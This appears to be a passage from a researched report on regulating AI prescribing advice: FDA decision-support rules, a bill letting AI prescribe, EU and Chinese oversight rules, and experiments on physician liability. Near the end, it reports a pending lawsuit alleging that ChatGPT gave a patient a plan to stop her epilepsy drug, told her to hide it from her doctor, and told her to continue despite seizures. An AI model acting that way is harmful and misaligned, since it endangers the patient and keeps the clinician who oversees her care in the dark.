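Once R-LLMC has selected a dose, another language model writes an explanation from the patient's recent readings. Pei and colleagues chose this order so that a persuasive argument could not influence the dose. But this means the explanation argues for a decision already made and does not report why the critic ranked that dose first. It can direct a doctor to relevant readings, but the doctor could miss a mistake in the critic's estimate because the explanation sounds sensible.

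## Device and prescribing law: when a clinician must be able to review the advice

In the United States, some treatment software is exempt from medical device regulation if, among other conditions, a health professional can examine the basis of each recommendation. Developers of exempt software can sell it without showing the FDA evidence that it works. Otherwise, they usually need the agency's permission first.

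### Four conditions for leaving device law

*Clinical decision support* is software that gives a health professional patient-specific advice and leaves the decision to that professional. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some of this software out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

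1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from another measuring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
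4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

The first two conditions concern what goes into the software. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose sensor counts as a pattern. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum. The third condition concerns who receives the advice and in what form. Software that advises patients fails this condition. In the FDA's view, software that issues a specific treatment directive also fails, because a directive replaces the professional's judgement.

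The fourth condition depends on the developer's intent, which the FDA assesses by looking at what the developer provides. It recommends that the software or its label name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also identify anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or the developer wants to keep it secret.

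Two of the FDA's examples show that whether a program is a device can depend on what it discloses to the doctor. Both programs rank treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression, by their outcomes in a database of clinical studies. The cancer program gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it meets the fourth condition. The depression program does neither, so it is a device, even if its ranking is just as good.

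The condition does not rule out machine learning, since a developer could describe a neural network's training data and test results in plain language. But the FDA also wants the professional to understand how the software reached its advice for this patient. Another of its examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails the condition partly because the doctor cannot find out which variables had the most influence. R-LLMC might fail similarly, because its explanations do not show why the system chose the dose.

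The FDA also holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly.

Congress also excluded from the exemption any software that meets the criteria for class III, the strictest device class. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can remove a particular function from the exemption, after notice and public comment, if the Secretary finds it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

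### What the January 2026 guidance changed

Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected software exempt from device law to offer a list of options. Critics said this forced developers to add artificial choices when guidelines favoured a single treatment, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. The FDA defended some of its stricter positions in January 2025, when it rejected a petition against them, but relaxed them a year later, according to an article in the National Law Review.

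The FDA published the new guidance on 6 January 2026 and a corrected version on 29 January. If only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions, the software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements. Lawyers call this *enforcement discretion*.

The distinction matters to developers because a company could spend years developing a single-answer product, and the FDA could then start enforcing the rule again without any new law from Congress. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute. In *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), it warns that a policy of this kind may not last from one administration to the next.

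The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate", but its examples suggest a broad reading. One program recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, although several antibiotics are often reasonable for such a patient. Another drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment that takes the patient's preferences into account, which implies that more than one plan could be appropriate. If these programs qualify, "only one option" may in practice mean that the software displays only one, and many programs that recommend treatment would meet that condition.

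The FDA pairs each example with a version that it would still regulate. The new policy applies to a program that predicts future heart attacks and strokes from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test, but not if it predicts them over the next 24 hours. It also applies to software that sorts patients with chronic back pain into a care pathway, but not to software that does so after an injury that may need immediate treatment.

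The January guidance also stopped treating urgency as a reason for software to fail the third condition, although several of its examples still mention urgency under that condition. The change makes little difference in intensive care, because software for urgent decisions still fails the fourth condition, and the policy on single recommendations covers only software that meets all the other conditions.

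### Three systems under the rule

The table applies the conditions to three hypothetical products. The first suggests antibiotics to a hospital doctor treating a stable patient with pneumonia. The second recommends a vasopressor dose every hour for a patient with septic shock, using a model whose reasons nobody can inspect. The third is a phone app that tells a person with diabetes how much insulin to take before a meal.

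| Condition | Antibiotic options from a guideline | Hourly sepsis dose | Insulin app for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image, signal or pattern | Met | Not met | Met if the patient types in single readings |
| Uses medical information | Met | Not met for the hourly readings | Met |
| Recommends to a professional | Met | Not met, because it gives a specific dose | Not met |
| Professional can review the basis | Met if the software shows the guideline and how the patient fits it | Not met | Not met |
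| Result | Not a device | Device | Device |

The antibiotic program closely resembles one of the FDA's examples of exempt software, a program that lists tests and treatments for pneumonia from clinical guidelines. If the antibiotic program listed one antibiotic instead of several, it would legally become a device, but the FDA would probably not enforce the device requirements. If its developer marketed it for patients going into septic shock, who need antibiotics urgently, the program would fail the fourth condition and the new policy would no longer cover it.

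The sepsis program does not qualify for the exemption, for several independent reasons. The FDA treats hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern, even when the software takes them from the patient's record. The program also recommends a specific dose and supports an urgent decision, so explaining its advice better would not make it exempt. The AI Clinician and the vasopressin model from OVISS would have the same problems if a company sold them for bedside use. By contrast, the FDA exempts software that may advise on intravenous fluids for the same patient but interprets a daily blood test, recommends several options and leaves the clinician time to think.

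The insulin app fails because no professional reviews the software's dose. The FDA's guidance lists almost the same product as an example of a device. The FDA can still allow a device onto the market if the manufacturer first meets its requirements, as it did with the insulin pumps that adjust doses every few minutes. In June 2026, UpDoc announced FDA clearance for software that uses language models to communicate with patients who have type 2 diabetes. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes it as an AI agent that can adjust medication doses and order laboratory tests. The law firm McGuireWoods warns organisations that use such products to consider state rules on the practice of medicine as well.

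Language models that advise professionals are harder to classify. A tool like AI Consult reads a clinician's notes, which are medical information, and sends its advice to the clinician. Whether it meets the fourth condition depends on what the clinician can check. If a tool cites a guideline, as AMIE does, the clinician can compare the advice with its supposed source. The citation does not show why the model produced the advice, but for a routine prescription, checking the advice against the guideline may be more useful than knowing the model's reasons.

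The FDA has not settled the question. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text or images. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the paper's proposed scale of risk, which runs from software that gives no direction, through software that directs an action or takes one under supervision, to software that acts alone. A second scale rates the consequences of relying on a wrong output. These categories resemble the four degrees of machine authority set out earlier, but they do not determine which products are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies this as the first important question left open. The FDA's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper proposes no change in policy.

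### Who may prescribe

Permission to sell a device does not include authority to prescribe with it. Under the U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". The prescription can be written or oral, and the pharmacist can refill it if the prescriber authorised refills. Dispensing a drug in any other way makes it misbranded, which violates federal law.

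Under the federal statute, states decide who holds such a licence. All of them license physicians to prescribe, but they differ in how much freedom they give nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. States can also restrict AI. The law firm Hooper Lundy describes California's AB 489 as prohibiting AI systems from functioning as licensed health professionals and limiting marketing that suggests clinical expertise. Utah, by contrast, has let AI systems issue some prescriptions under waivers of its own rules.

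These laws cause no difficulty when a physician accepts a recommendation and signs the order, because the physician is the prescriber. They become a problem when software issues the prescription itself. A refill that the doctor authorised in advance is still based on the doctor's decision, but once the authorised refills run out, the pharmacist needs a new prescription from someone the law recognises as a practitioner.

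A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), would classify some AI systems as practitioners who can prescribe drugs. The bill's operative text, reproduced in the policy database AGORA (2025), requires both that a state statute authorise the technology to prescribe the drug in question and that the FDA have approved, cleared or authorised the technology under one of four sections of device law, including the section for emergency use.

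The bill would not require a person to review the AI's prescriptions. A state could add that requirement, or allow the AI to prescribe some drugs and not others. The wording also leaves some important questions open:

- The FDA must have authorised the technology, but the text does not specify that it must have done so for prescribing. A court might read that requirement into it, because the FDA authorises devices for particular uses.
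- The state's permission must come from a statute. It is unclear whether a waiver from a regulator would be enough, even if a statute gave the regulator power to grant waivers.
- The new definition would apply only to one subsection of federal drug law. A separate provision of the U.S. Code requires a practitioner's written prescription for most dispensing of Schedule II drugs, which include strong opioids, so the bill would probably not let an AI prescribe them.

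Decision-support software that qualifies for the exemption can advise doctors without FDA clearance, but under the bill it could not become a practitioner without clearance. A developer would therefore have to meet stricter requirements for a product that prescribes than for one that only advises, even if both used the same model. That seems reasonable, because nobody checks the prescribing product's decision before it takes effect.

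Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day. BillTrack50 (2025) lists one sponsor and no later action, and in July 2026 PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) still showed the bill in committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. An earlier bill with the same aim has lapsed. Federal law does not currently name AI as a practitioner.

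### Human oversight in Europe and China

In European law, by contrast, a doctor's ability to check the software does not exempt it from device regulation. In a 2017 case brought by Philips France and the French industry association Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. In the United States, the FDA lists drug interaction warnings among its examples of exempt software.

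Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions generally falls into class IIa or higher, and an independent body has to assess it before sale. That assessment also makes an AI product "high-risk" under the EU AI Act. Article 14 of the Act then requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

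- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

These measures must be as strong as the system's risks, autonomy and setting require. Another article requires hospitals and other professional users to give the task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A patient who uses an app at home has no such duty, so the app's design has to provide most of the protection.

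The opaque sepsis program could therefore reach the European market if it passed the device assessment and met the Act's other requirements. Article 14 requires that people be able to interpret and override the output, which is a weaker requirement than being able to review the basis of each dose. It is stricter than the American exemption in that it covers the whole period of use and requires a way to stop the system.

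The duty does not apply to medical devices yet. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027 for AI in such products, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 August 2028. The European Commission has also proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through device law, in which case Article 14 would not apply to them directly.

China's rule on prescriptions is narrower but firmer. In 2022 its National Health Commission and traditional medicine authority issued trial rules for supervising online medical care. The rules require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription personally, and they strictly forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. AI software also may not impersonate the doctor or take the doctor's place in the consultation.

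These rules apply to online care, so they do not prevent hospital systems such as RL-DITR and iNCDSS from displaying insulin doses for a doctor to accept or change. They would block an online service that issued prescriptions without a doctor. A harder case is a service in which AI drafts each prescription and a doctor approves it with one click, because the prescription carries the doctor's name even though the doctor may have contributed little to it.

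### Whether review by a professional is enough

The case for lighter regulation begins with the doctor, who can notice that the patient looks worse than the record suggests, remember a bad reaction that nobody wrote down, and refuse the advice. Software that applies a published guideline also adds no new claim about treatment, since the evidence is in the guideline. Requiring a separate FDA review of every such program would delay useful tools and could leave the market to companies that can afford the process. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, emphasises cost, access and consumer autonomy in *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026). Device regulation also does not guarantee good evidence, because many products only have to be substantially equivalent to older ones.

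The exemption is easiest to defend for drug-interaction warnings and lists of guideline treatments, and harder to defend when the doctor cannot easily reproduce the software's judgement. The four conditions require an opportunity for review, but not evidence that doctors use it. The Imperial simulation showed that physicians can miss even extreme doses despite being prompted to check.

Review can quickly become nominal when a system makes frequent recommendations. A system that recommends a new dose every hour for each of 20 intensive care patients makes 480 recommendations a day. If a doctor took three minutes to review each one, the reviews would take 24 hours, so the unit would need a doctor on duty day and night just to do them. The FDA's rule on urgent decisions keeps such a system under regulation, which is a strong argument for the rule.

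The rule offers less protection in an ordinary clinic. A ten-minute appointment for high blood pressure is not time-critical in the FDA's sense, but it leaves no time to read the studies behind a recommendation. The FDA's cancer example assumes that the doctor receives full study reports and has the time and training to assess them. A busy doctor is more likely to check whether the advice looks familiar, which does not distinguish bad advice from good advice that is new.

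The number of options on the screen probably matters less to safety than the FDA's earlier guidance implied. A doctor who always picks the first drug on a ranked list is in effect following a single recommendation, and the FDA has always been willing to exempt ranked lists. Relaxing the rule on single recommendations was therefore a modest change, provided that clinicians can actually review the basis for the advice, as the fourth condition requires.

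Developers could test whether their product meets the condition, and the FDA's guidance mentions that some may need usability testing to find out. A useful test would plant errors in the advice, as the Imperial simulation did, but give clinicians only the time they would have at work. If users missed most of the planted errors, the product would have a weak claim to the exemption, even with a complete label.

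## Following or rejecting AI advice: what jurors and courts may hold against a physician

A physician who reviews an AI's advice also takes on legal risk. If the patient is injured, a court may ask why the physician followed or rejected the advice. Legal scholars predicted in 2019 that American physicians would be safest giving standard care, whatever the software recommended. In later experiments, potential jurors also held it against physicians if they overruled the software, even when they gave standard care.

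### Why standard care looked safest

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) describes a hypothetical physician choosing a drug dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. There are eight cases, depending on whether the hospital's AI recommends the standard dose or an unusual one, whether its advice is right for this patient, and whether the physician follows it.

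| AI recommends | Right for this patient? | Physician | Patient receives | Outcome | Physician probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Follows | Standard care | Good | No |
| Standard care | Yes | Rejects | Non-standard care | Injury | Yes |
| Standard care | No | Follows | Standard care | Injury | No |
| Standard care | No | Rejects | Non-standard care | Good | No |
| Non-standard care | Yes | Follows | Non-standard care | Good | No |
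| Non-standard care | Yes | Rejects | Standard care | Injury | No |
| Non-standard care | No | Follows | Non-standard care | Injury | Yes |
| Non-standard care | No | Rejects | Standard care | Good | No |

Four of the cases end well, so the patient has no injury to sue over. In the other four, the physician is probably liable after giving non-standard care and probably safe after giving standard care, whatever the AI advised. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, a trade report on the analysis, Price and colleagues concluded that the safest legal use of AI was to confirm what the physician already intended to do.

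That would waste any recommendation that improves on current practice. But the table treats standard care as one known treatment, which it often isn't. Doctors in the California and Pittsburgh hospitals in OVISS, for example, started vasopressin at very different noradrenaline doses. American courts typically protect a physician who follows the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession, so a physician who started it at a dose between the two could probably defend that choice whether or not an AI had recommended it. The prediction matters most for advice that hardly any physician would give unprompted.

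### How potential jurors judged the physician

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the four injury cases in an experiment. In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, race and sex. Each participant read one version of the ovarian cancer story, in which the hospital routinely used a system called Oncology-AI that had all the relevant regulatory approvals. The system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a dose of 4,500 mg. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version.

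Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician in similar circumstances could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability. After excluding people who failed comprehension checks and a few others, the researchers analysed 1,356 ratings.

| AI recommended | Physician | Care given | Participants | Mean rating (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | Standard | 401 | 5.77 (5.60 to 5.95) |
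| Standard dose | Rejected | Non-standard | 311 | 3.87 (3.68 to 4.07) |
| Non-standard dose | Accepted | Non-standard | 360 | 5.09 (4.91 to 5.27) |
| Non-standard dose | Rejected | Standard | 284 | 4.55 (4.35 to 4.75) |

Tobia and colleagues call this pattern "follow both", because participants gave credit for standard care and for following the AI. Following the AI raised the mean rating by 1.22 points (5.77 against 4.55 for standard care, and 5.09 against 3.87 for non-standard care), and giving standard care raised it by 0.68. Participants therefore thought it more reasonable to give five times the usual dose on the AI's advice than to give the usual dose against it. Price and colleagues had expected the law to protect the physician who gave the usual dose, not the one who gave five times as much.

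Some of the 1.22 points may reflect hindsight. Because every patient came to harm, a physician who rejected the advice had always rejected advice that turned out to be right. Participants may have been reacting to a missed chance they could see, and might have judged a physician who ignored a human colleague just as severely. The exclusions were also uneven across the four groups. If the groups began at about the same size, the researchers dropped roughly 22% of those who read that the physician accepted standard advice and 45% of those who read that the physician rejected non-standard advice. The results held when the researchers included everyone.

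A trial would differ from the survey in more important ways. Expert witnesses could explain what a fivefold overdose of chemotherapy does to a patient. The judge would instruct the jurors, and they would deliberate together. If the physician had clearly given standard care, the judge might well dismiss the case before a jury saw it. Most malpractice cases settle, though lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

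Tobia and colleagues also point out that a physician's legal risk depends on both how likely the treatment is to cause harm and how likely a jury is to blame the physician for that harm. Suppose an AI recommends standard care that the physician has good reason to think wrong for this patient. Following the advice carries a 20% risk of injury, and a jury would blame the physician for 30% of such injuries, so the risk of liability is 6%. Rejecting it carries a 5% risk of injury and a 60% chance of blame if an injury occurs, so the risk of liability is 3%. In this example, rejecting the advice is safer for both the patient and the physician, even though a jury would be more likely to blame the physician for an injury.

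### The effect shrinks in a replication

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians from German academic hospitals. The physicians' responses matter because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide whether care was negligent. The last two rows of the table are averages of the means above them.

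| | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Rejects standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Accepts non-standard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejects non-standard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Credit for following the AI | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Credit for standard care | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

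(The paper prints the third figure for physicians as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the earlier finding still holds. Americans ranked the four decisions in the same order, but the credit for following the AI fell by about two-thirds. The new study also asked participants to imagine themselves as jurors and told them that causation was not in dispute, so the drop may not mean that attitudes to AI had changed. Whatever the reason for the drop, the original experiment does not give a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

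German physicians were the most lenient group and rated accepting standard and non-standard advice about equally. Their higher ratings for standard care could be due to chance. Tacconelli and colleagues report that ratings for accepting and rejecting non-standard advice were statistically equivalent in every group. The evidence for this is weak among the physicians, because the interval includes an advantage of 0.67 points for accepting, nearly as large as the difference they showed between accepting and rejecting standard advice.

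### Radiologists who overrule an AI

Neither experiment included a physician who worked without AI, so neither can show whether having the software raises or lowers the risk. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study of diagnosis that did include one. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) puts the share at 72.9% when the AI had found the bleed, so disagreeing with the AI hurt the radiologist much more than agreeing with it helped.

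Participants judged radiologists less harshly when they knew how often the AI was wrong. In the case where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third when participants learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. Participants who knew the AI's error rate were also more forgiving of radiologists who had overruled it.

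A physician who rejects a recommended dose would have trouble using that defence. A sepsis dosing system has no comparable error rate, because nobody sees how each patient would have fared on the other dose. The physician's lawyer could present any existing trial results, but not the share of recommendations that were wrong.

Bernstein's group also found that the order of work affects blame. In an experiment with 282 people, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% thought a radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read a scan only once, with the AI's warning already on it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the warning. A routine that looks careful to a jury may protect the patient less than it seems to. Physicians in the Imperial simulation chose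 a dose first and still missed some unsafe ones.

### If using AI becomes standard care

Standard care changes as physicians change what they do. If following AI advice becomes common, two answers in the table by Price and colleagues could reverse, both in cases where the AI recommends something unusual. A physician who followed wrong advice could argue that competent colleagues also follow the AI. One who rejected correct advice could be liable for the injury, even after giving what used to be standard care.

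Physicians will probably be protected for following AI advice before they are penalized for rejecting it. A physician can rely on the practice of a respectable minority, so following AI can become defensible before most of the profession accepts it. The same rule would still protect physicians who kept to the older treatment, so both choices might be safe for some years. The Americans in the 2023 replication already judged them roughly that way.

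The change will probably come one use at a time, as guidelines recommend particular systems and physicians adopt them. Judging by the trials described earlier, it could start with automated insulin delivery, which did better than usual care in type 2 diabetes. A patient might eventually argue that a clinic should have offered it. iNCDSS was shown only to be not much worse than senior physicians, so a hospital has no obvious duty to install it. The 18 American and European surgeons in focus groups reported by Medical Economics (2025) did not consider AI part of the current standard of care, though many expected that to change.

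Even then, competent use would not require a physician to follow every recommendation. A physician who approved one of the extreme noradrenaline doses from the Imperial simulation could hardly defend the decision by saying that the AI recommended it.

The standard of care may also come to cover advice that patients get from chatbots. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, cite a survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medicines because of it. Etkin and Joralemon argue that physicians, who already have to ask what a patient is taking, may also need to ask whether a chatbot has advised the patient to stop a drug or consider a new one. No court has yet imposed that duty, but asking takes a few seconds and could prevent a dangerous drug interaction.

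### Dividing responsibility between physician, hospital and developer

A dosing system may work well in the hospital where its developer trained it and badly in a second hospital, whose patients are older. If a physician at the second hospital accepts a harmful dose that the system recommends, the patient could sue the physician for negligence, even though the physician did not choose the software and could not see how it performed on other patients.

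An American hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees. Many hospital physicians are independent contractors, but a court may still hold the hospital liable for a contractor's negligence if the hospital presented the physician as acting on its behalf and the patient relied on that. Both grounds require the physician to have been negligent, so neither applies if any competent colleague would also have accepted the dose.

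The hospital also has its own duty to take reasonable care to check that its medical staff are competent, both when it admits them and periodically afterwards. A patient could argue for a similar duty to test software before using it and to keep testing it. The nearest precedents concern equipment. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about jaw implants, a New Mexico appeals court refused to make the hospital strictly liable for a defective design. It left open whether a hospital could be negligent for failing to investigate an implant's safety, but worried that such investigations might be expensive and repeat the FDA's work. That concern is weaker for decision-support software exempt from device law, because the FDA may never have reviewed it.

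Developers can face claims for negligence and *product liability*. In negligence, the patient must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, for instance by ignoring test results for older patients. Product liability is stricter and makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. The defect may be in the design, the manufacture of the individual item, or the warnings. The dosing system might have a design defect because of its training data, or a warning defect because its label did not mention that data.

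American courts have mostly hesitated to apply product liability to health software, which they have tended to see as a service that supports a physician's decision. Federal law can also block claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred state-law claims about the safety of a device that had passed the FDA's strictest review. It had allowed such claims in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), where the FDA had found only that the device was substantially equivalent to an older one. Most AI devices reach the market by that easier route, so their makers lack the protection of *Riegel*. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether federal law blocks claims about new kinds of device that the FDA reviews and places in class II, such as Control-IQ.

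The *learned intermediary doctrine* gives developers another possible defence. American courts created it for drug manufacturers, who meet their duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing clinician, because the clinician knows the patient and can pass on the warnings that matter. Etkin and Joralemon think it may also protect developers of software that advises clinicians. The doctrine covers only claims about missing warnings, so it would not excuse a badly designed model. It also fits opaque software poorly, because a physician cannot warn a patient about a fault that nobody has disclosed.

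When a chatbot advises a patient directly, no clinician stands between them, so the reason for the defence no longer applies. Software that issues prescriptions itself, as Doctronic's does in Utah, also raises licensing questions.

Contracts agreed before any lawsuit can also change who pays. A developer may require the hospital to cover the developer's losses, or may accept liability itself to reassure buyers. The maker of IDx-DR, a system that screens for diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries the system causes.

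Jurors may shift blame in ways the law doesn't provide for. *Blaming the Machine* describes an experiment in which people could assign fault to an AI itself in the first stage.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) gave 199 US participants stories about accidental harm involving generative AI, including one about a weight-loss plan. A third of the participants put some of the blame on the AI. When the researchers explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, that blame often shifted to the user, who in a hospital is the physician, and even to the victim.

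### The few decided cases

No American court appears to have decided whether a physician was negligent to follow or reject an AI's treatment recommendation. Tacconelli and colleagues cite the shortage of real negligence cases as a reason for running experiments. The most closely related decisions concern developers, and they reach different conclusions.

In a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. If other courts reason the same way, liability could depend on a contract term that the physician may never have read.

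In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal district court held in May 2025 that a chatbot can count as a product in a claim about defective design, despite the disclaimers in its terms of service. The companies and the family settled in January 2026, before any appeals court had considered the point. The case did not concern medical treatment, but lawyers have since brought similar claims against OpenAI.

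A pending suit against OpenAI involves advice that is closer to prescribing. The parents of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle allege that she died after following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her epilepsy drug, according to *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor"), a report on the Israeli news site Ynet (גואטה, 2026). They claim that ChatGPT told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue it after she began having seizures. OpenAI responded that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention. No court has tested the allegations yet. If they are true, no physician had a chance to intervene, so the suit will reveal little about a physician's duties.

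### What medical boards and the profession expect

State medical boards license physicians and can discipline them whether or not a patient sues, but they have no power over AI software. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the boards' national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), holds the physician ultimately responsible for using AI and accountable for any harm.

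The policy expects physicians to have a reason for following or rejecting a recommendation. Following one without a rationale may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from a recommendation should record why, and the reason should generally be that following it would not have met the standard of care. Read strictly, that requirement leaves too little room for ordinary choices, such as rejecting the AI's choice of drug because the patient prefers another acceptable one.

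FSMB does not want boards to ban opaque systems. It accepts that a physician may be unable to explain each step, but still expects "a reasonable interpretation" of how the AI reached its output. For some systems, no physician could honestly give one. For example, R-LLMC's written explanations do not show why it selected a dose. FSMB also expects the physician to explain why the treatment met the standard of care, which is more realistic.

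Under the policy, hospitals and insurers that select AI tools should also train physicians, show them performance reports and review the tools regularly. But a board can't discipline a hospital for failing to do so. The New Mexico Medical Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) applies its expectations to physicians regardless of who introduced the AI.

Professional organizations have more recently taken two different approaches. In May 2026, the Federation of State Medical Boards set up a group to draft guidance on AI that performs clinical tasks with little or no physician supervision (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). In November, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the association wants developers held responsible,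 along with hospitals and insurers that require physicians to use a particular product.

### Product liability in the European Union

European patients will soon have a clearer claim against developers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computer or in the cloud, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. An injured patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless.

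Most patients could still be unable to prove a defect in a neural network, so the directive makes proof easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer may try to rebut the presumption.

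These rules could change whom patients sue. *Explainability matters* (2025) argues that patients may pursue the practitioner or hospital even when the software was at fault, because a defect is so hard to prove. Making defects easier to prove weakens that incentive. But the test for a defect is whether the product offers the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a harmful dose does not by itself mean that a system fails it. A sepsis system that saved more patients than doctors did would still recommend the wrong dose for some of them.

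The directive leaves claims against careless physicians and hospitals to national law. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion, the AI Liability Directive, to help people suing over someone's fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. So a patient who sues a German physician for accepting an AI's recommended dose still generally has to prove negligence under German law, probably through a court-appointed expert.

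### Blame for a system the physician cannot inspect

Physicians expect to be held responsible when they prescribe with AI advice. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with physicians about a drug recommendation tool. One said that as the prescriber, "it's still 100% on me". Some felt protected by institutional guidelines, and one worried that recording whether they had accepted the AI's advice could affect their liability. That worry is reasonable, because clinicians at Penda often failed to act on red alerts, and in an American lawsuit a record of an ignored alert would help the patient's lawyer.

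It seems unfair to blame physicians for a fault they had no means of finding. They did not choose the training data, usually cannot examine the model, and often did not choose the product.

The argument for holding physicians responsible is that they can see the patient and may notice that she is breathless, learn that she would rather avoid a drug, or remember a reaction missing from the record. On this view, the decision remains the physician's even when someone else advises on it. A physician in *It's still 100% on me* (2026) compared AI advice to another doctor's opinion, and recalled a malpractice case in which a colleague had consulted someone else, departed from the guidelines and been liable for the injury.

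AI advice is only partly comparable to a colleague's. Unlike a colleague, software can't explain to the physician why it suggested a dose, and the patient can't sue it. Its developer may also have disclaimed responsibility in the licence.

Whether a physician should be blamed for following bad AI advice depends largely on whether the physician could have seen the error. If the AI recommended a litre of fluid for a patient in obvious heart failure, the physician was best placed to stop it. If the developer had paired each dose with measurements taken after it, as many sepsis studies have done, nobody at the bedside could have known. Blaming the physician for the developer's error would do little to prevent similar ones. It might also lead physicians to refuse good advice, or to accept all advice, good or bad, if they expect juries to punish them for disagreeing with the AI.

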